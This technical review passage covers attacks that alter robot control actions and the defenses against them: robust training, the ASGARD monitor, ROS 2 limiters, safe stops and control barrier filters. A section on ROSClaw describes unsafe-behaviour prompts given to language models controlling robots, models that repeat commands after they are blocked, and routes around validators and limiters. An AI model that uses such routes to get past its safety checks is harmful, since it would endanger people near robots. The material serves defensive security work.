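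The team compared the two attacks on a simulated spacecraft that has to land on a pad. With a total budget of 3 spread over five steps, only the planned attack reduced the policy's reward. With a budget of 5, both attacks reduced it, but the planned one did so much more. In one run, the planned attack mostly altered the vertical engine, and the craft touched down, rose again and hovered until time ran out. With larger budgets, the advantage of planning shrank because both attacks were already severe. Each result comes from only ten episodes, but the team found the same general pattern in several simulated walking and hopping tasks. A policy that withstands a steady disturbance of a given size may therefore still fail when the same total disturbance comes at chosen moments.

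These attacks required knowledge of the policy's weights. In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) removed that requirement by training a second policy to steer a simulated robot to a destination the attacker chose. One version of the attacker received the robot's sensor readings and the policy's actions. Another received only the actions and the distance to the attacker's destination, and did better. In the simpler of two tasks, with destinations at least 0.5 units apart, it brought the robot to the attacker's destination about 11 times per 1,000-step episode, compared with about 6 for the version with sensor readings. Lee and colleagues suggest that the actions contained enough information and that the sensor readings acted as noise in training.

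Keeping a policy's weights and sensor data secret may therefore do little to protect a robot whose action channel is open. However, the attacker needed a working copy of the policy, or a close substitute, to practise on. It also had to overcome the policy's corrections, because the policy observed the robot's true position after each push and tended to steer back at the next step.

In *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022) multiplied the torque at each joint of a walking robot by a fixed factor 1 + δ, with every δ between −0.5 and 0.5, and searched for the set of factors that most reduced the robot's reward. Their best search method kept a population of candidate sets, combined them and retained those that reduced the reward most. It used only the rewards from repeated simulations, so it needed no access to the network.

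The simulated four-legged robot had eight joints. In the strongest attack the search found, torque rose by 33% to 49% on three legs but changed by less than 10% on the fourth. This uneven amplification unbalanced the robot and tended to make it fall. Across 1,000 runs at each attack strength, the reward dropped clearly once the search could change torques by 30% or more. A 49% increase is a gain of 1.49, far below the limit of 10 in the wheeled-robot example. A legged robot can fall well before its joint control becomes mathematically unstable, so a gain below the stability limit can still be harmful.

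A simulated humanoid with 17 joints kept its reward at every strength tested. Otomo and colleagues suggest that it had learned to avoid falling because it fell so often in training, or that it was less sensitive because fewer of its feet touched the ground. They describe the humanoid as robust, but their best method did no better on it than random guessing, and failing to find a harmful set of factors does not prove that none exists.

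### Training a policy to expect interference

The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) distinguishes defenses that prepare a policy before use (robust training) from those that protect it while it runs (robust inference). Action-robust training is in the first group. It trains a policy against an adversary, as with the two-legged robot TopA, but this adversary interferes with the policy's actions.

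Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, defined two versions. In the probabilistic version, the adversary replaces the policy's action with its own, ā, with probability α. In the noisy version, it mixes the two at every step:

a′ = (1 − α) a + α ā

When α is 0.1, if the policy outputs 0.5 and the adversary chooses −1, the robot performs 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.35. The probabilistic version resembles an occasional hard shove, and the noisy version resembles a constant force, such as an unexpected load.

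In most of the simulated tasks, both versions beat ordinary training when Tessler and colleagues changed the robot's mass or replaced some actions with random ones. Both often did better without any disturbance too, perhaps because the adversary made the policy explore more widely. But in a pole-balancing task, the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary training, and the team suggests that the adversary may have been too strong for the policy to learn the task. The comparisons also didn't include a deliberate opponent.

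In *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) trained a policy for the simulated spacecraft while a deliberate attack, the step-by-step one from 2019, altered its actions. A reward above 2.5 means that the craft landed and shut off its engine. A reward between 1 and 2.5 means that it landed but left the engine running, and a lower reward means that it crashed or flew away. Under attack, the ordinary policy averaged 0.74 and the adversarially trained policy 2.39. Without an attack, both averaged 2.21. When the attack spread its changes more evenly over the two engine controls, the adversarially trained policy averaged 2.00 under attack and the ordinary one 0.60, but the adversarially trained policy's average without an attack fell to 1.74. The tests used the same kind of attack and the same budget as training, so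 they don't show how the policy would cope with a stronger or better-timed attack.

Training a separate adversary is also expensive. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, avoid it by putting the worst case directly into the estimate from which the policy learns. Reinforcement learning often uses a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after action a in state s. Their version assumes that the worst permitted change will follow at every later step:

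Q_adv(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Q_adv(s_next, a_next + δ) ]

R is the immediate reward, and ε is the largest change the adversary may make to any one part of the action. Training then adjusts the policy to increase a weighted combination of this pessimistic estimate and the ordinary one. Where the two estimates would change the network in opposing directions, the method removes the conflicting part of each change. Nie and colleagues report greater robustness in several simulated tasks with little loss of normal performance.

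These methods prepare a policy for limited interference, and a large gain can exceed the limits. A gain g changes an action a by (g − 1)a. If training limits that change to ε = 0.1, it covers gains of up to 2 for an action of size 0.1 but only up to 1.1 for an action of size 1. In Tessler and colleagues' noisy version, interference mixes two permitted actions, and the result is always permitted. If actions range from −1 to 1, a gain of 3 turns 0.8 into 2.4, which the policy would never have experienced in training.

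Starting adversarial training from a trained policy may also matter. In the 2020 black-box study, training from scratch failed, while fine-tuning a finished policy cut the attacker's successes by nearly half, from 10.8 to 6.0 per episode in one test. Without an attack, however, the fine-tuned policy reached its proper destination 9.4 times per episode instead of 11.5. The benefit of fine-tuning also depended heavily on the random starting point. The policies that best resisted the attack often used the largest or smallest permitted action, which wears out real machinery.

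### ASGARD: correcting the action after the policy

An outsider can still change a robustly trained policy's actions after it sends them. *ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) therefore puts a second network, the monitor, between the policy and the motors of a simulated four-rotor drone. The monitor receives every action, altered or not, and sends a corrected version to the motors.

ASGARD builds on the code of an earlier drone controller. In *ARMOR*, Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained that controller to fly safely when an attacker falsifies its sensor readings. It completed 83% to 94% of simulated missions, depending on the sensor attacked, and never crashed in those tests. But Dash and colleagues assumed that an attacker could not alter the onboard software or the actuators, so they did not address action attacks.

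The drone in the ASGARD study flies between waypoints. Its policy outputs four numbers: pitch (forward or backward movement), roll (sideways movement), thrust (climbing or descending) and gain, which scales the drone's overall speed. The attacker adds a bias to one or more of these numbers after the policy writes them to memory and before the actuators read them. Because gain scales speed, adding a bias to it multiplies the drone's speed. If the normal gain were 10, a bias of 15 would multiply the speed by 2.5, and a bias of −15 would reverse the movement at half speed. The paper does not state the normal value, so readers cannot convert its results into the g of the wheeled-robot example.

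Training has a teacher phase and a student phase. In the teacher phase, the simulator gives an encoder network the drone's position, orientation and speeds, together with information that a real drone would not have, including which output is under attack, by how much and for how long. The encoder compresses all this into 15 numbers, l. The policy learns to fly from l, and a further network predicts the state ŝ that the drone should reach next if nobody alters the action. The monitor M then computes

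ã = M(l, a′, ŝ)

where a′ is the action it received and ã is the action it sends to the motors. It learns from a mixture of clean and attacked steps, with the policy's original action as the right answer in both. It therefore learns to leave clean actions alone and repair altered ones, without a separate stage that decides whether an attack is under way. During this phase the simulated drone flies on the monitor's output, so the policy also learns with the monitor's mistakes.

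In the student phase, a new encoder learns to reproduce the teacher's 15 numbers, and the actions that result from them, without the privileged information. Its inputs are the drone's physical state over the last 80 time steps and the actions the drone carried out. A new monitor learns to match the teacher's corrections. The policy stays the same, and the finished drone uses it with the student encoder and monitor.

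Salehi and Pattabiraman compared ASGARD with ARMOR and with a plain reinforcement learning controller. They trained ARMOR on action attacks for the comparison, so it had a chance to adapt to them. A mission succeeded if the drone came within 5 metres of its waypoint in time and without crashing. The table shows crash rates in brackets.

| Output attacked | Bias range | Longest attack | Plain reinforcement learning | ARMOR | ASGARD |
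|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | −4 to 4 | 90 s | 18% (69%) | 25% (57%) | 95% (0%) |
| Roll | −1 to 1 | 90 s | 19% (80%) | 23% (75%) | 94% (0%) |
| Thrust | −5 to 5 | 120 s | 61% (3%) | 68% (0%) | 97% (0%) |
| Gain | −15 to 15 | 150 s | 64% (35%) | 85% (14%) | 94% (0%) |
| All four | −1 to 1 each | 60 s | 0% (100%) | 0% (100%) | 67% (10%) |

The two controllers without a monitor completed more missions under the gain attack than under any other, even though it had the widest range and lasted longest. But they crashed more often under it than under the thrust attack, and the attacks' ranges use different scales, so the success rates do not show that amplification is generally milder than other interference. ASGARD's advantage over ARMOR was smallest under the gain attack, at 9 percentage points, compared with 70 under the pitch attack. With all four outputs under attack, 23% of ASGARD's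 missions neither succeeded nor crashed, which means the drone ran out of time.

Further tests used attacks that were missing from training. When trained only on pitch attacks, ASGARD completed 80% of missions under roll attacks, 60% under thrust attacks and 91% under gain attacks. ARMOR with the same training completed 18%, 50% and 80%, respectively. When trained only on gain attacks, ASGARD completed 81% under roll attacks and 96% under thrust attacks, but 44% under pitch attacks. An integrator who trains such a monitor should therefore include attacks on every output. When the bias on roll grew slowly, ASGARD completed every mission and ARMOR crashed in all of them. The paper gives no slow-attack results for the other outputs.

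### What the monitor depends on

The comparison leaves out the action-robust methods. Salehi and Pattabiraman cite the work of Tessler, Tan and their colleagues but use ARMOR as their strongest competitor because it had outperformed adversarial training. However, ARMOR had outperformed it against false sensor readings, which are a different problem. The results therefore show that ASGARD does much better than a controller whose outputs are unprotected, but they don't show how much of that gain a well-trained policy could achieve without a monitor.

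Some of the measurements are also hard to interpret. The paper does not state how many missions each percentage represents, so a gap as small as the one between 85% and 94% might be due to chance. It defines drift as the average distance from the target waypoint during an attack, and reports no more than 0.61 metres for any controller, even where every mission ended in a crash. Such small drift is difficult to reconcile with a success threshold of 5 metres.

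All the tests took place in simulation, with one model of drone. On a real drone, wind, worn propellers and sensor delays would also make the movement differ from the prediction. The monitor might misclassify these effects as an attack and alter a correct action. Salehi and Pattabiraman leave real hardware and other robots for future work.

ASGARD's security depends on an attacker being unable to change the monitor. The study assumes that the encoder, policy and monitor are stored in read-only memory, while the actions, which change at every step, have to be stored in memory that an attacker can write to. Read-only memory would protect the networks' weights, but not the 15 numbers from the encoder, the predicted state or the monitor's output, which also change at every step. If an intruder altered the corrected action after the monitor produced it, nothing would check the change before it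 reached the motors. The monitor reduces the opportunities for tampering, but eliminating them would require protected memory or a separate computer next to the motors.

The policy computes its action from l, which the monitor also receives. In principle, the monitor could learn to ignore the action it receives and recompute the policy's action from l, which would make it a second copy of the policy in a safer place. If an integrator can protect the monitor and its inputs, running the policy itself there might give similar protection with a simpler design, and it may be easier to verify than training a network to undo attacks. The study does not test this alternative.

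The monitor is trained to reproduce the policy's original action, so it does not check whether that action is safe. If an intruder sends a hostile command and the policy responds with a violent movement, a perfect monitor would pass that movement to the motors unchanged.

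## What do fixed limits on commands stop?

A fixed limit compares each number in a command or action with a bound that an engineer chose in advance. It works without a record of who sent the number or what the policy computed, so unlike ASGARD's monitor, it also catches an excessive action that came from the policy itself. But a robot can still do a lot of harm when every number is within bounds.

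### Seven checks in a row

UniLabSim's *Hardware Safety Layers*, a deployment guide for policies trained in simulation, lists seven protections to put between the policy and the motor driver. It assumes the policy outputs joint targets. The right-hand column follows from how each check works and is not part of the guide.

| Layer | What it does | What still gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Format check | Rejects an action with the wrong data type, the wrong number of values, or a value that is infinite or not a number | Any well-formed action |
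| Range clamp | Replaces a joint target beyond its limit with the limit | Harmful combinations and sequences of permitted targets |
| Limit on change per step | Rejects or clamps a target too far from the previous one | Many small steps in quick succession |
| Rate limit | Caps how fast a target may move per second | Slow movement in the wrong direction |
| Watchdog | Holds the last safe target, or enters a safe state, if no fresh action arrives in time | Wrong actions that arrive on time |
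| Posture monitor | Raises a fault if the body's roll or pitch leaves its permitted range | Harm done while the robot is upright |
| Operator stop | Cuts motor torque at once | Harm done before the operator reacts |

A limit on change per command is less secure than a limit on change per second, because an attacker can get around it by sending commands faster. A limit of 0.1 radians per command allows 5 radians per second when the policy sends 50 commands a second, but 50 radians per second if an attacker sends 500. A per-second limit that uses the robot's own clock stays the same however many commands arrive.

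The guide recommends running the checks on the robot's computer, in the program that controls the motors. UniLabSim's own code for the Unitree G1 humanoid is only a simulated prototype, so the checks are a sensible design but have no measured results to support them.

### Why the order matters

The format check has to come first because an ordinary clamp mishandles NaN and infinity. NaN, short for "not a number", is what a computer stores for an undefined result such as zero divided by zero. The clamp tests whether a value is above the upper limit or below the lower one, but every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so NaN passes through. If a rate limiter then stores it as the previous output, every later output can become NaN too. The clamp replaces infinity with the maximum, so an obviously broken message becomes an instruction to move at full permitted speed.

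*velocity_smoother.cpp*, a source file in the widely used ROS 2 navigation package Nav2, ignores any velocity message that contains NaN or infinity. On each cycle, it then checks the age of the last command, clamps the speeds, limits the acceleration, and finally sets to zero any speed too low for the motors.

The clamp should also come before the rate limit. Suppose the clamp is 1 metre per second, the rate limit is 2.5 metres per second squared, and somebody requests 3 metres per second for two seconds and then zero. If the rate limiter comes first and stores its own output, the stored value climbs to 3 while the clamp holds the robot at 1. After the request drops to zero, the stored value takes 0.8 seconds to fall back to 1, and the robot travels another 80 centimetres at full speed before it starts to slow. With the clamp first, the robot slows immediately and stops within 20 centimetres.

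This order has a smaller drawback. If an operator lowers the speed limit from 1 to 0.5 metres per second while the robot is moving, the rate limiter reduces the speed gradually, so the robot exceeds the new limit for 0.2 seconds.

### Clamp or reject?

Clamping suits values that a properly working sender might produce, such as a planner's request for 1.1 metres per second where the limit is 1. A request for 50 metres per second almost certainly comes from a fault or an intruder. Rejecting it makes more sense, because clamping it would still move the robot at 1 metre per second.

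Clamping can also change the direction of travel. Nav2 clamps each part of a command separately. Its default forward limit is 0.5 metres per second, so a command to drive at 1 metre per second while turning at 0.5 radians per second keeps its turning rate but loses half its speed. The radius of the curve shrinks from 2 metres to 1, and the robot may cut a corner that the planned path would have cleared. Nav2 has an option that scales all parts of a command together, but it is off by default and applies only to the acceleration limit.

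Rejecting a command leaves open what the robot should do instead. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) describes a runtime that replaces an action with zeros when the robot enters or comes within 8 centimetres of a forbidden zone. This zeroes the whole action, including the gripper command, and on a two-armed robot it zeroes the actions of both arms even if only one is near the zone. A zero action may not keep the robot still. In the formula for target angles given earlier, q* = q₀ + s_a · π, replacing the policy's output with zero sends every joint towards its resting pose, which could topple a robot in mid-stride.

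Some commands also need a reply. In ROS 2, one program starts a long task such as "drive to this point" by sending a goal, which another program accepts or refuses. (ROS 2 calls this mechanism an "action", which is unrelated to a policy's action.) Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026) explain in *ROSMonitoring in Action* that silently dropping a forbidden goal leaves the sender waiting for a reply, so the monitor must return a valid refusal. If the robot has already accepted the goal, the monitor must cancel it, because blocking the progress messages would hide the movement without stopping it.

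Their monitor stopped a simulated mobile robot from moving its arm or opening its gripper while driving, and the robot continued to its destination. In separate benchmarks, the monitor added roughly 5 to 17 milliseconds per goal, which is negligible for a drive that takes a minute but would matter for a rapid series of short tasks.

### Before the policy or after it?

A fixed limit can restrict the command before the policy acts on it. If the limit matches the range used in training, it keeps out speeds above those the policy practised. A later limit on joint targets cannot replace it, because a policy that receives an out-of-distribution command may output joint targets that are each permitted but still make the robot fall.

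A limit can bound an amplified action only if it comes after both the policy and the point where the outsider interferes. UniLabSim's prototype multiplies the policy's output by a scale factor, adds the resting pose and then clamps the result, so the clamp still applies if somebody doubles the scale factor. The clamp does not help if somebody doubles the stiffness k_p, because the joint controller uses k_p after the clamp and the same permitted target then produces twice the spring torque. Bounding that torque requires another limit in the joint controller or the motor electronics. UniLabSim also keeps the scale factor, the stiffness and the joint limits in one configuration file, so an intruder who can edit that file could change all three.

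Nav2's smoother limits velocities, so it can act before or after a policy, depending on whether the policy receives or outputs them. On a legged robot whose policy turns velocities into joint targets, the smoother acts before the policy and does not limit amplified joint targets. It acts after the policy on a wheeled robot whose policy outputs velocities.

Joint limits usually have to be wide, since a walking robot may need most of its range to recover from a stumble. In the joint attacks by Otomo and colleagues, torque rose by less than half. A limit at the motor's maximum would let through many increases of that size. Single-joint limits also miss harmful combinations. *Towards Low-Gravity Planetary Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a legged robot with two joints connected by a linkage, which makes it necessary to limit the sum of their angles as well as each angle.

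A policy should be trained with the limits it will have in use, since otherwise those limits will change its behaviour. The low-gravity robot has the same angle limits in simulation and on the hardware. *SwingBot* (2026) trained a humanoid to swing from its arms and found that the policy worked on the real robot only if its commands were clamped to the joint limits measured on that robot. In simulation, the policy completed the task with or without the clamp.

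### A robot that obeys every limit

The wheeled robot from the previous section shows how little a clamp may achieve. It measures its position error e every 0.1 seconds, and its policy outputs a velocity of −2e. An outsider multiplies that by 12, above the stability limit of 10, and a clamp after the outsider caps the speed at 1 metre per second:

v = clamp(−24e, −1, 1)

If the robot starts 5 centimetres beyond its target, the amplified velocity is −1.2 metres per second, which the clamp reduces to −1. In 0.1 seconds the robot moves 10 centimetres and ends up 5 centimetres short of the target. The next velocity is +1.2, which the clamp reduces to +1, and the robot returns to where it started. It keeps swinging between +5 and −5 centimetres at full permitted speed, reversing ten times a second, even though every velocity it receives is within the limit.

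Without the clamp, the error would grow by 40% at each update, and after ten updates the robot would be 1.4 metres from its target with a requested speed of about 35 metres per second. The clamp limits the total swing to the maximum speed times the update interval, here 10 centimetres. But the robot still cannot settle, and the reversals would strain its gears, shake its load and endanger anybody standing close.

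A rate limit makes the reversals gentler. At 2.5 metres per second squared, Nav2's default, the velocity can change by at most 0.25 metres per second at each update. The table compares the results, assuming the limiter runs once per update and the robot follows the velocity exactly.

| Limits | Start | Eventual swing | Top speed | Full cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 cm from target | Grows by 40% per update | No limit | 0.2 s |
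| 1 m/s clamp | 5 cm from target | ±5 cm | 1 m/s | 0.2 s |
| Clamp and rate limit | At rest, 5 cm from target | ±5 cm | 0.5 m/s | 0.8 s |
| Clamp and rate limit | At rest, 1 m from target | ±20 cm | 1 m/s | 1.6 s |

In the last row, the robot reaches the target at full speed and the rate limit prevents it from turning round quickly, so it swings four times as wide as with the clamp alone. A rate limit can also worsen the motion of a robot that worked well without one. With a gain of 5, this robot reaches its target in one update if there are no limits, but with both limits and a start 1 metre away, it overshoots by 10 centimetres before it settles.

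An oscillation monitor would check the pattern of commands rather than the size of each one. The simplest version counts how often the velocity changes sign. A threshold of four reversals in a second would detect the clamped robot's oscillation in about half a second. It would not detect either rate-limited robot, since they reverse only 2.5 and 1.25 times a second, so an engineer who adds a rate limit may also have to lengthen the monitor's time window. A longer window causes more false alarms, for example from a robot whose job is to shuttle back and forth. Also checking whether the position error is shrinking would help.

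The monitor must then respond, for example by stopping the robot or, less drastically, by lowering the clamp. At 0.1 metres per second, the swing in this example shrinks to 1 centimetre in total. A legged robot's joints reverse at every stride, so a monitor would need separate thresholds for each joint and gait.

### Late and repeated commands

A watchdog stops the robot when commands stop arriving. The Nav2 manual page *Velocity Smoother* gives a default timeout of 1 second. A robot moving at Nav2's default maximum of 0.5 metres per second would travel half a metre in that time and another 5 centimetres while braking. A shorter timeout reduces this distance but causes more unnecessary stops on a poor network.

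An intruder who keeps publishing commands also keeps the watchdog from triggering, even if the rightful operator has lost the connection. Delayed commands can do the same. In *Stop “Ghost Commands” on Bad Wi-Fi*, a ROS forum thread from May 2026, a developer described robots that carry out a delayed command after their situation has changed, or receive a burst of delayed commands at once. The developer's program, ros2_kinematic_guard, sits between the incoming commands and the robot's controller. It compares the last two commands with the last two measurements of the robot's motion and computes a score from their timing, the acceleration the commands demand, and the mismatch between requested and measured movement. If the score exceeds a threshold, the program stops the motion, discards the stored commands and waits for fresh ones.

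In the accompanying test, one program delays, duplicates, bunches and replays commands, the guard filters them, and a third program simulates the robot's movement. The guard checks 20 times a second, so it can respond in about 50 milliseconds. In the example output, it scored a disturbed stream at 5.749 and set both speeds to zero. The thread shows how such a check could work, but it gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or results from a real robot.

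The guard would detect little wrong with the oscillating robot by comparing commands with motion, because the robot moves exactly as commanded. The guard's acceleration check should trigger, because reversing from −1 to +1 metre per second in 0.1 seconds requires an acceleration of 20 metres per second squared.

Another engineer in the thread pointed out that an instant stop is unsafe for many robots, and a different one recommended timestamps for remote driving. The robot stamps each video frame with the time on its own clock, the operator's device sends that timestamp back with the next command, and the robot ignores commands based on a frame more than, say, half a second old. This avoids comparing two clocks that may differ. It works well against network delay, but an intruder who can write messages could attach a recent timestamp unless the robot also verifies the sender.

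A third reply noted that ros2_control, the standard ROS 2 framework for running motor controllers, already discards outdated commands and limits speed. The developer later agreed in the same thread that hard stops at this level had been a mistake. The project's successor, which the developer announced in *[Release] runtime_integrity v0.3-alpha*, reports mismatches without interfering with commands.

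### When stopping is itself dangerous

For a fixed industrial arm, cutting power is usually a reasonable last resort. But according to *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), a humanoid needs a controller that keeps its balance and brings it to a safe position to stop safely. UniLabSim's operator stop disables torque whatever the robot is doing, so a standing humanoid would collapse. That may still be better than letting it continue, but an assessor should count the fall as an effect of the stop.

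The usual alternative is to set the velocity command to zero. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* that this fails if the robot is already running or turning too hard to recover. They trained a separate stopping policy for the Unitree G1. In simulation, it stopped the robot safely from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states taken from recorded human movement. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 metres per second, and the limit of what the robot could recover from was around 2 to 3 metres per second.

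Whether a stop succeeds also depends on when it is triggered, as it did for Cassie. In another simulated test, Long and colleagues ran 59 motion sequences and triggered the stop near the riskiest point of each, ten times per sequence. Every stop succeeded on 45 sequences, but at least seven of the ten failed on five others. Their full system therefore estimates whether a stop is still possible. If it isn't, the system switches the joints to damping, so they resist movement but hold no position. An outsider who can trigger the stop might do so when it is likely to fail, so the stop channel needs protection as well.

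A posture monitor often acts even later, when the robot is already tilting and the only choice left may be how to fall. *SafeFall* (2025) found that damping was the best of the simple options it compared, but a policy trained to fall did better in every fall direction.

### The limiters that come with ROS 2

Integrators often start with the limiters in Nav2 and ros2_control. Nav2's smoother limits velocity commands from a planner. ros2_control has one limiter in its controller for bases with two driven wheels and another that acts on each joint.

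| | Nav2 velocity smoother | ros2_control wheel controller | ros2_control joint limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 0.5 m/s and 2.5 rad/s by default | Off unless set | Taken from the robot's description file |
| Acceleration limit | 2.5 m/s² and 3.2 rad/s² by default | Off unless set | Optional |
| Command timeout | 1 second | 0.5 seconds | Left to the controller |

ros2_control's parameter list gives the wheel controller's default timeout and its inactive limits. According to ROS's *diff_drive_controller*, the controller can also limit jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, and publish the limited command so that engineers can compare it with the request. The code treats a limit set to NaN as switched off, so a configuration mistake that produces NaN could remove the limit.

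ros2_control's *Controller Manager* documents a setting that clamps joint commands to the limits in the robot's description file. It is on by default in the development version, and nobody can change it while the program runs. The description file can, however, switch off the limits for a single joint. In an example from ROS's guide to joint limiting, position, speed and effort limits are active, but acceleration and jerk limits are not. An assessor should therefore read the startup log, which lists the active limits for each joint. The description file also needs protection against the tampering that Moulard and colleagues described.

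Nav2's limits are easier to change. Its smoother accepts new maximum speeds and accelerations while the robot is moving, and checks little more than that they have the right sign. Another program with permission to change settings could raise the speed limit from 0.5 to 5 metres per second. The smoother's stated purpose is to reduce wear on motors, so an integrator who relies on it for security needs to restrict who can change its settings.

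### Other routes to the motors

If a speed limit covers only one command topic, a model can exceed it by using another topic or changing a parameter. *ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in a system that lets large language models operate ROS 2 robots. Every request from the model passes through a validator, which rejects speeds above 1 metre per second or 1.5 radians per second and returns the reason. The validator also restricts the model to an allowlist of permitted routes. On a small wheeled robot called TurtleBot3, the model could publish velocities, send navigation goals and read sensors, but it could not call other services or change parameters.

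The team gave each of four models 100 prompts designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, such as "Maximum speed, no limits". The share of prompts that led to at least one blocked request ranged from 9% for GPT-5.2 to 43% for Llama 4 Maverick. The validator blocked every request outside the rules, but the design nearly guaranteed that result because the count came from the validator's own log, which would not include a request that bypassed it.

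In 19% of failed tasks, the model kept sending the same command after it was blocked, and ROSClaw had no rule to end the loop. Cardenas and colleagues plan to limit the number of attempts, after which the system would use a fallback or an emergency stop. The speed limits also don't restrict patterns of movement. When asked to "shake and bake", one model drove the robot back and forth four times at 0.3 metres per second, well within the limits.

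ROSClaw restricts the language model but not other programs on the network, so an intruder can bypass its validator by publishing directly to the velocity topic. The same weakness affects ros2_kinematic_guard and Nav2's smoother, which read commands from one topic and publish limited ones to another. If any program may publish to the second topic, an intruder can bypass the limiter. To prevent this, the integrator has to turn on ROS 2's security features and allow only the limiter to publish there, or put the limits inside the motor controller, which every command must pass through.

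## How does a filter judge whether an action is safe right now?

A speed of 1.2 metres per second may be harmless in an empty hall and dangerous beside a person, but a fixed limit treats both cases alike. The robot's safety depends on whether it can stop in the space it has. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives a formula for the distance it needs:

D = vτ + v² / (2b) + m

Here v is the speed, τ is the delay before the robot starts to brake, b is the deceleration and m is a margin. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, a deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 20 centimetres, a robot moving at 1.2 metres per second needs 95 centimetres of clear floor. It can continue if it has 3 metres. If something blocks its view and it can be sure of only 80 centimetres, it has to slow down.

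With the same values, the highest speed from which the robot can stop is about 2.6 metres per second with 3 metres of clearance, 1.0 with 80 centimetres and 0.3 with 30 centimetres. A fixed limit that covered all three cases could be no higher than 0.3 metres per second. A filter that measures the clearance can raise and lower the limit as the robot moves.

### The safe set

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from an obstacle. If it is 1.5 metres away and moving towards the obstacle at 2.5 metres per second, it hasn't broken the rule yet. But braking at 1.6 metres per second squared, it needs almost 2 metres to stop, so it will break the rule whatever it does next. An action can violate no constraint now and still make a later failure unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes as the basic difficulty in safety-critical control.

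A filter therefore works with two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no rule at this moment. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, define a safe set as a part of the constraint set in which the robot can always remain: from each state in it, some permitted sequence of actions keeps the robot inside. For the braking robot, if we ignore the delay, the largest safe set consists of the distances d and speeds v for which

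v² ≤ 2b (d − 0.5)

At 1.5 metres this allows 1.8 metres per second, and at 0.7 metres it allows 0.8. A larger safe set leaves the policy more freedom. The smaller set "stationary and at least 0.5 metres away" is also a safe set, but a filter that used it would never let the robot move.

When the policy proposes an action, a least-change filter computes which actions would keep the robot in the safe set and selects the one closest to the proposal. If the proposal is among them, the filter passes it on unaltered. A clamp works similarly, but its permitted range is fixed, while the filter's depends on the robot's current state.

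### The barrier condition

The filter needs a quick test for each action, because it cannot search through every possible future 50 times a second. A control barrier function, h(x), provides one. It is positive when the robot's state x is inside the safe set, zero on the set's edge and negative outside.

In the 1940s the mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed that a system never leaves such a set if h is not decreasing whenever the system is on the edge. That condition places no restriction on a robot until it reaches the edge. Some later methods forbade h to decrease anywhere, which would stop a robot from ever approaching an obstacle. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the compromise now in common use:

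ḣ ≥ −α h

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. (The general version allows other increasing functions of h in place of αh.) Deep inside the safe set, where h is large, it may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and on the edge it may not fall at all. A quantity that obeys this rule can never drop below h(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero but does not reach it.

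In the example with one obstacle, let h = d − 0.5. If the robot drives straight at a stationary obstacle at speed v, the distance shrinks at that speed, so ḣ = −v. The condition becomes −v ≥ −α(d − 0.5), or

v ≤ α (d − 0.5)

The table shows how the filter, with α set to 1 per second, responds to a hostile command of 3 metres per second and to an ordinary command of 0.4 metres per second.

| Distance to obstacle (m) | Highest permitted speed (m/s) | Hostile command of 3 m/s becomes | Ordinary command of 0.4 m/s becomes |
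|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 3.5 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

If the hostile command continues, a robot that starts 1.5 metres away is at 0.87 metres after one second, 0.64 after two and 0.55 after three. It slows smoothly and never reaches the 0.5-metre line. In the last row, the robot is already too close, perhaps because a wheel slipped, and the condition makes it back away. Ames and colleagues consider this recovery a practical advantage, since noise and modelling errors can push a real machine out of its safe set.

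The filter makes the same correction whether the 3 metres per second came from an intruder, a faulty planner or an amplified action, so it does not need to recognise an attack. This holds provided the filter acts after the interference and its distance reading is right.

An approaching person changes the calculation. If the person walks towards the robot at speed w, the distance shrinks at v + w, and the limit becomes

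v ≤ α (d − 0.5) − w

When a person 1.5 metres away walks toward the robot at 1.2 metres per second, the limit on the robot's forward speed is −0.2 metres per second, so the robot must already be backing away. A filter that treated the person as stationary would let the robot drive forward at 1 metre per second.

### Finding the smallest change

Most robots can move in more than one direction, so there are usually many safe actions to choose from. For many machines, engineers can write the motion as ẋ = f(x) + g(x)a, where a is the action, f describes what the robot would do without it, and g describes how the action changes the motion. The filter then solves

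minimise ‖a − a_policy‖²  subject to  ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)a) ≥ −α h(x)

The first part measures the squared difference from the policy's action. The second is the barrier condition, which uses ∇h, the slope of h in each direction of the state, to calculate ḣ. Because the condition is linear in a, the problem is a quadratic program, which standard software can solve within a robot's control cycle. With one condition and no limits on the action, the solution has a direct formula.

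For a robot that can move in any direction on a floor, let n be an arrow of length 1 that points at the obstacle. The speed of approach is n · a, and the formula is

a_safe = a_policy − max(0, n · a_policy − α(d − 0.5)) n

Suppose the obstacle is 1.5 metres away, ahead and to the left, with n = (0.8, 0.6), and a hostile command makes the policy request (3, 0), or 3 metres per second straight ahead. The robot would approach the obstacle at 2.4 metres per second, which is 1.4 more than the filter allows. The filter subtracts 1.4n and gets (1.88, −0.84), so the robot slows down and veers right, past the obstacle.

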